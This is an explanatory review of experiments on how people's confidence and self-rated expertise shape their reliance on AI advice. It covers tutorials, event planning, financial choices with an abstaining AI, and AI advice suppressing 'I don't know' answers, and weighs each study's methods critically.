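Between the two sets of questions, half of the participants took a tutorial of four more questions. When they got one wrong, they saw the right answer and an explanation of why theirs was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four.

He and colleagues followed the 87 people in the tutorial group who had misjudged their first score. Their average error in judging their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had overestimated themselves then took good AI advice more often (36% of the time, up from 24%), and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, although that rise wasn't statistically significant. The 37 who had underestimated themselves became less accurate, falling from 73% to 55%, and got worse both at taking good advice and at rejecting bad advice.

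He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the second group think they were better than the AI, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since it would move both groups towards the average on the next six questions with or without a tutorial. The fairest test compares everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and on the second set He and colleagues found no difference that met their threshold for significance. The tutorial may have helped some people and harmed others, or it may have had little effect.

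### People who think they are experts

Other experiments measure how skilled people think they are without testing whether they are right. In the first study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. They could ask to see a plan written by GPT-4 for each event, and did so 81% of the time.

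People who were more confident in their own planning asked the AI for advice less often. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-confidence was associated with about 80% lower odds of asking. Among those who did ask, the more confident wrote plans less like the AI's. These results support the claim that confidence governs the use of advice, but the researchers didn't randomly assign confidence, and they had no measure of planning skill that would identify people in the middle of the range.

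Declining advice seems to have led to less complete plans. Plans made without it contained 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for plans made with it. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues decided at random who saw the AI's plan, and the gap was 12 percentage points instead of 28. Some of the first gap therefore probably came from differences between the people who asked for advice and those who didn't. ChatGPT also marked the plans, and may have favoured those that resembled its own.

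The advice also had a drawback. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second study, people who saw the AI's plan included 18% of the removed steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. A confident planner who ignored the AI would miss many useful suggestions but might be more likely to think of the steps it had left out.

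In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. Their 455 participants rated their own financial skills and then made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones, and the AI recommended only good ones. For roughly half of the participants, the AI always gave advice. The others were told that it would advise them only when it judged that its input would help. For two decisions it displayed "No advice available", but the researchers had chosen those two at random.

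On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended something other than the person's first choice. The table shows how often people switched to its recommendation.

| | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by self-rated skill | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

When the AI always gave advice, people who thought of themselves as experts took it about half as often as the others. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because the AI sometimes recommended one good option to a person who had already chosen the other. To measure under-reliance, Wolczynski and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the self-rated experts had first chosen a bad option. Early on, these experts accepted the advice about 60% of the time, whether or not their AI would later abstain. After the abstentions began, the rate rose to 67% for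 those whose AI sometimes abstained and fell to 41% for those who received advice every time. These percentages come from only 182 answers in all.

Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts grew tired of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis the lower effort accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point rise in acceptance.

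When the researchers sorted people by the accuracy of their first answers instead of by self-rating, the effect of abstention no longer differed between groups, so how expert people thought they were mattered more than how accurate they were. But the "experts" were the 30% of an online sample who rated themselves highest. Many probably had well short of professional knowledge, and some may have been the partly informed, overconfident people the claim describes. The researchers couldn't identify them because the study had no separate middle group and no independent test of financial knowledge.

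Wolczynski and colleagues report that, in a study by Jussupow and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. If under-reliance keeps growing with experience, the most experienced people neglect advice most, rather than those with intermediate experience. However, the comparison covers only novices and experienced radiologists, so it can't show what happens between them.

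### When advice raises confidence

According to the claim about partial knowledge, confidence determines whether people use advice. Advice can also change confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because language models learn mostly from text and often invent such details. Participants could always decline to answer.

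| "Don't know" or no answer (no money at stake) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% |

In the first four studies, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer. In Study 4 it appeared automatically, and the result was much the same.

Study 2 also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of the questions right, while those with AI had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right. If we treat the scale as a percentage, the bias index was about +2 points without AI, which is almost no overconfidence, and +66 with it. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random from the same pool.

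This is strong evidence that access to an adviser can make people surer of wrong answers, but weaker evidence that the adviser made them think they knew more themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues asked how confident people were in their answer, which often came from the AI. Someone who believes that an AI is right three times in four could copy its answer, report 75% confidence and still know that they have never noticed the turtle. Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The experiments used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the questions correctly, so people may have been judging the AI by better advice than they got here.

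Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. In some groups, each right answer earned 10 cents, each wrong one cost 10 cents, and "don't know" cost nothing. In Study 3, paid participants with AI said "don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Based on the published averages, paid participants would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

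None of the five experiments sorted people by how much they knew about films, so they don't show whether people with partial knowledge are especially prone to this effect. They do suggest a complication for the claim, because taking advice can also give people a little knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore throat, for example, may become so sure they have a cold that they see no reason to call a doctor, who would be a better adviser.

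Whether this happens depends partly on how long the extra confidence lasts, and the evidence on that conflicts. In the second study by Colombatto and colleagues, 300 people planned four events, and half of them saw an AI's plan for the second and third. The researchers conclude that seeing the advice raised people's confidence in their own planning. But average self-confidence after planning, adjusted for confidence beforehand, was the same in both groups. The only difference was that confidence before and after planning was less closely linked among people who saw the advice, as would happen if unsure people became surer and sure people less so. On the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, having seen the advice made no difference to self-confidence.

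Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews research that points the other way. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. In another, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI's event plan may have had a weaker effect because event planning gives people little idea of how well they have done, and because the AI didn't say how sure it was of the plan.

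AI may also change which people are overconfident. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people using AI scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The Dunning–Kruger pattern became flatter or disappeared.

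One possible reason is that the AI narrowed the differences between people's scores. Suppose a weak and a strong student would score 6 and 14 out of 20 without AI, and each guesses 12. The weak student overestimates by 6 and the strong one underestimates by 2. If AI help raises their scores to 12 and 14, and each now guesses 17, they overestimate by 5 and 3. The gap between their errors has shrunk from 8 points to 2, although neither has become better at judging their own work.
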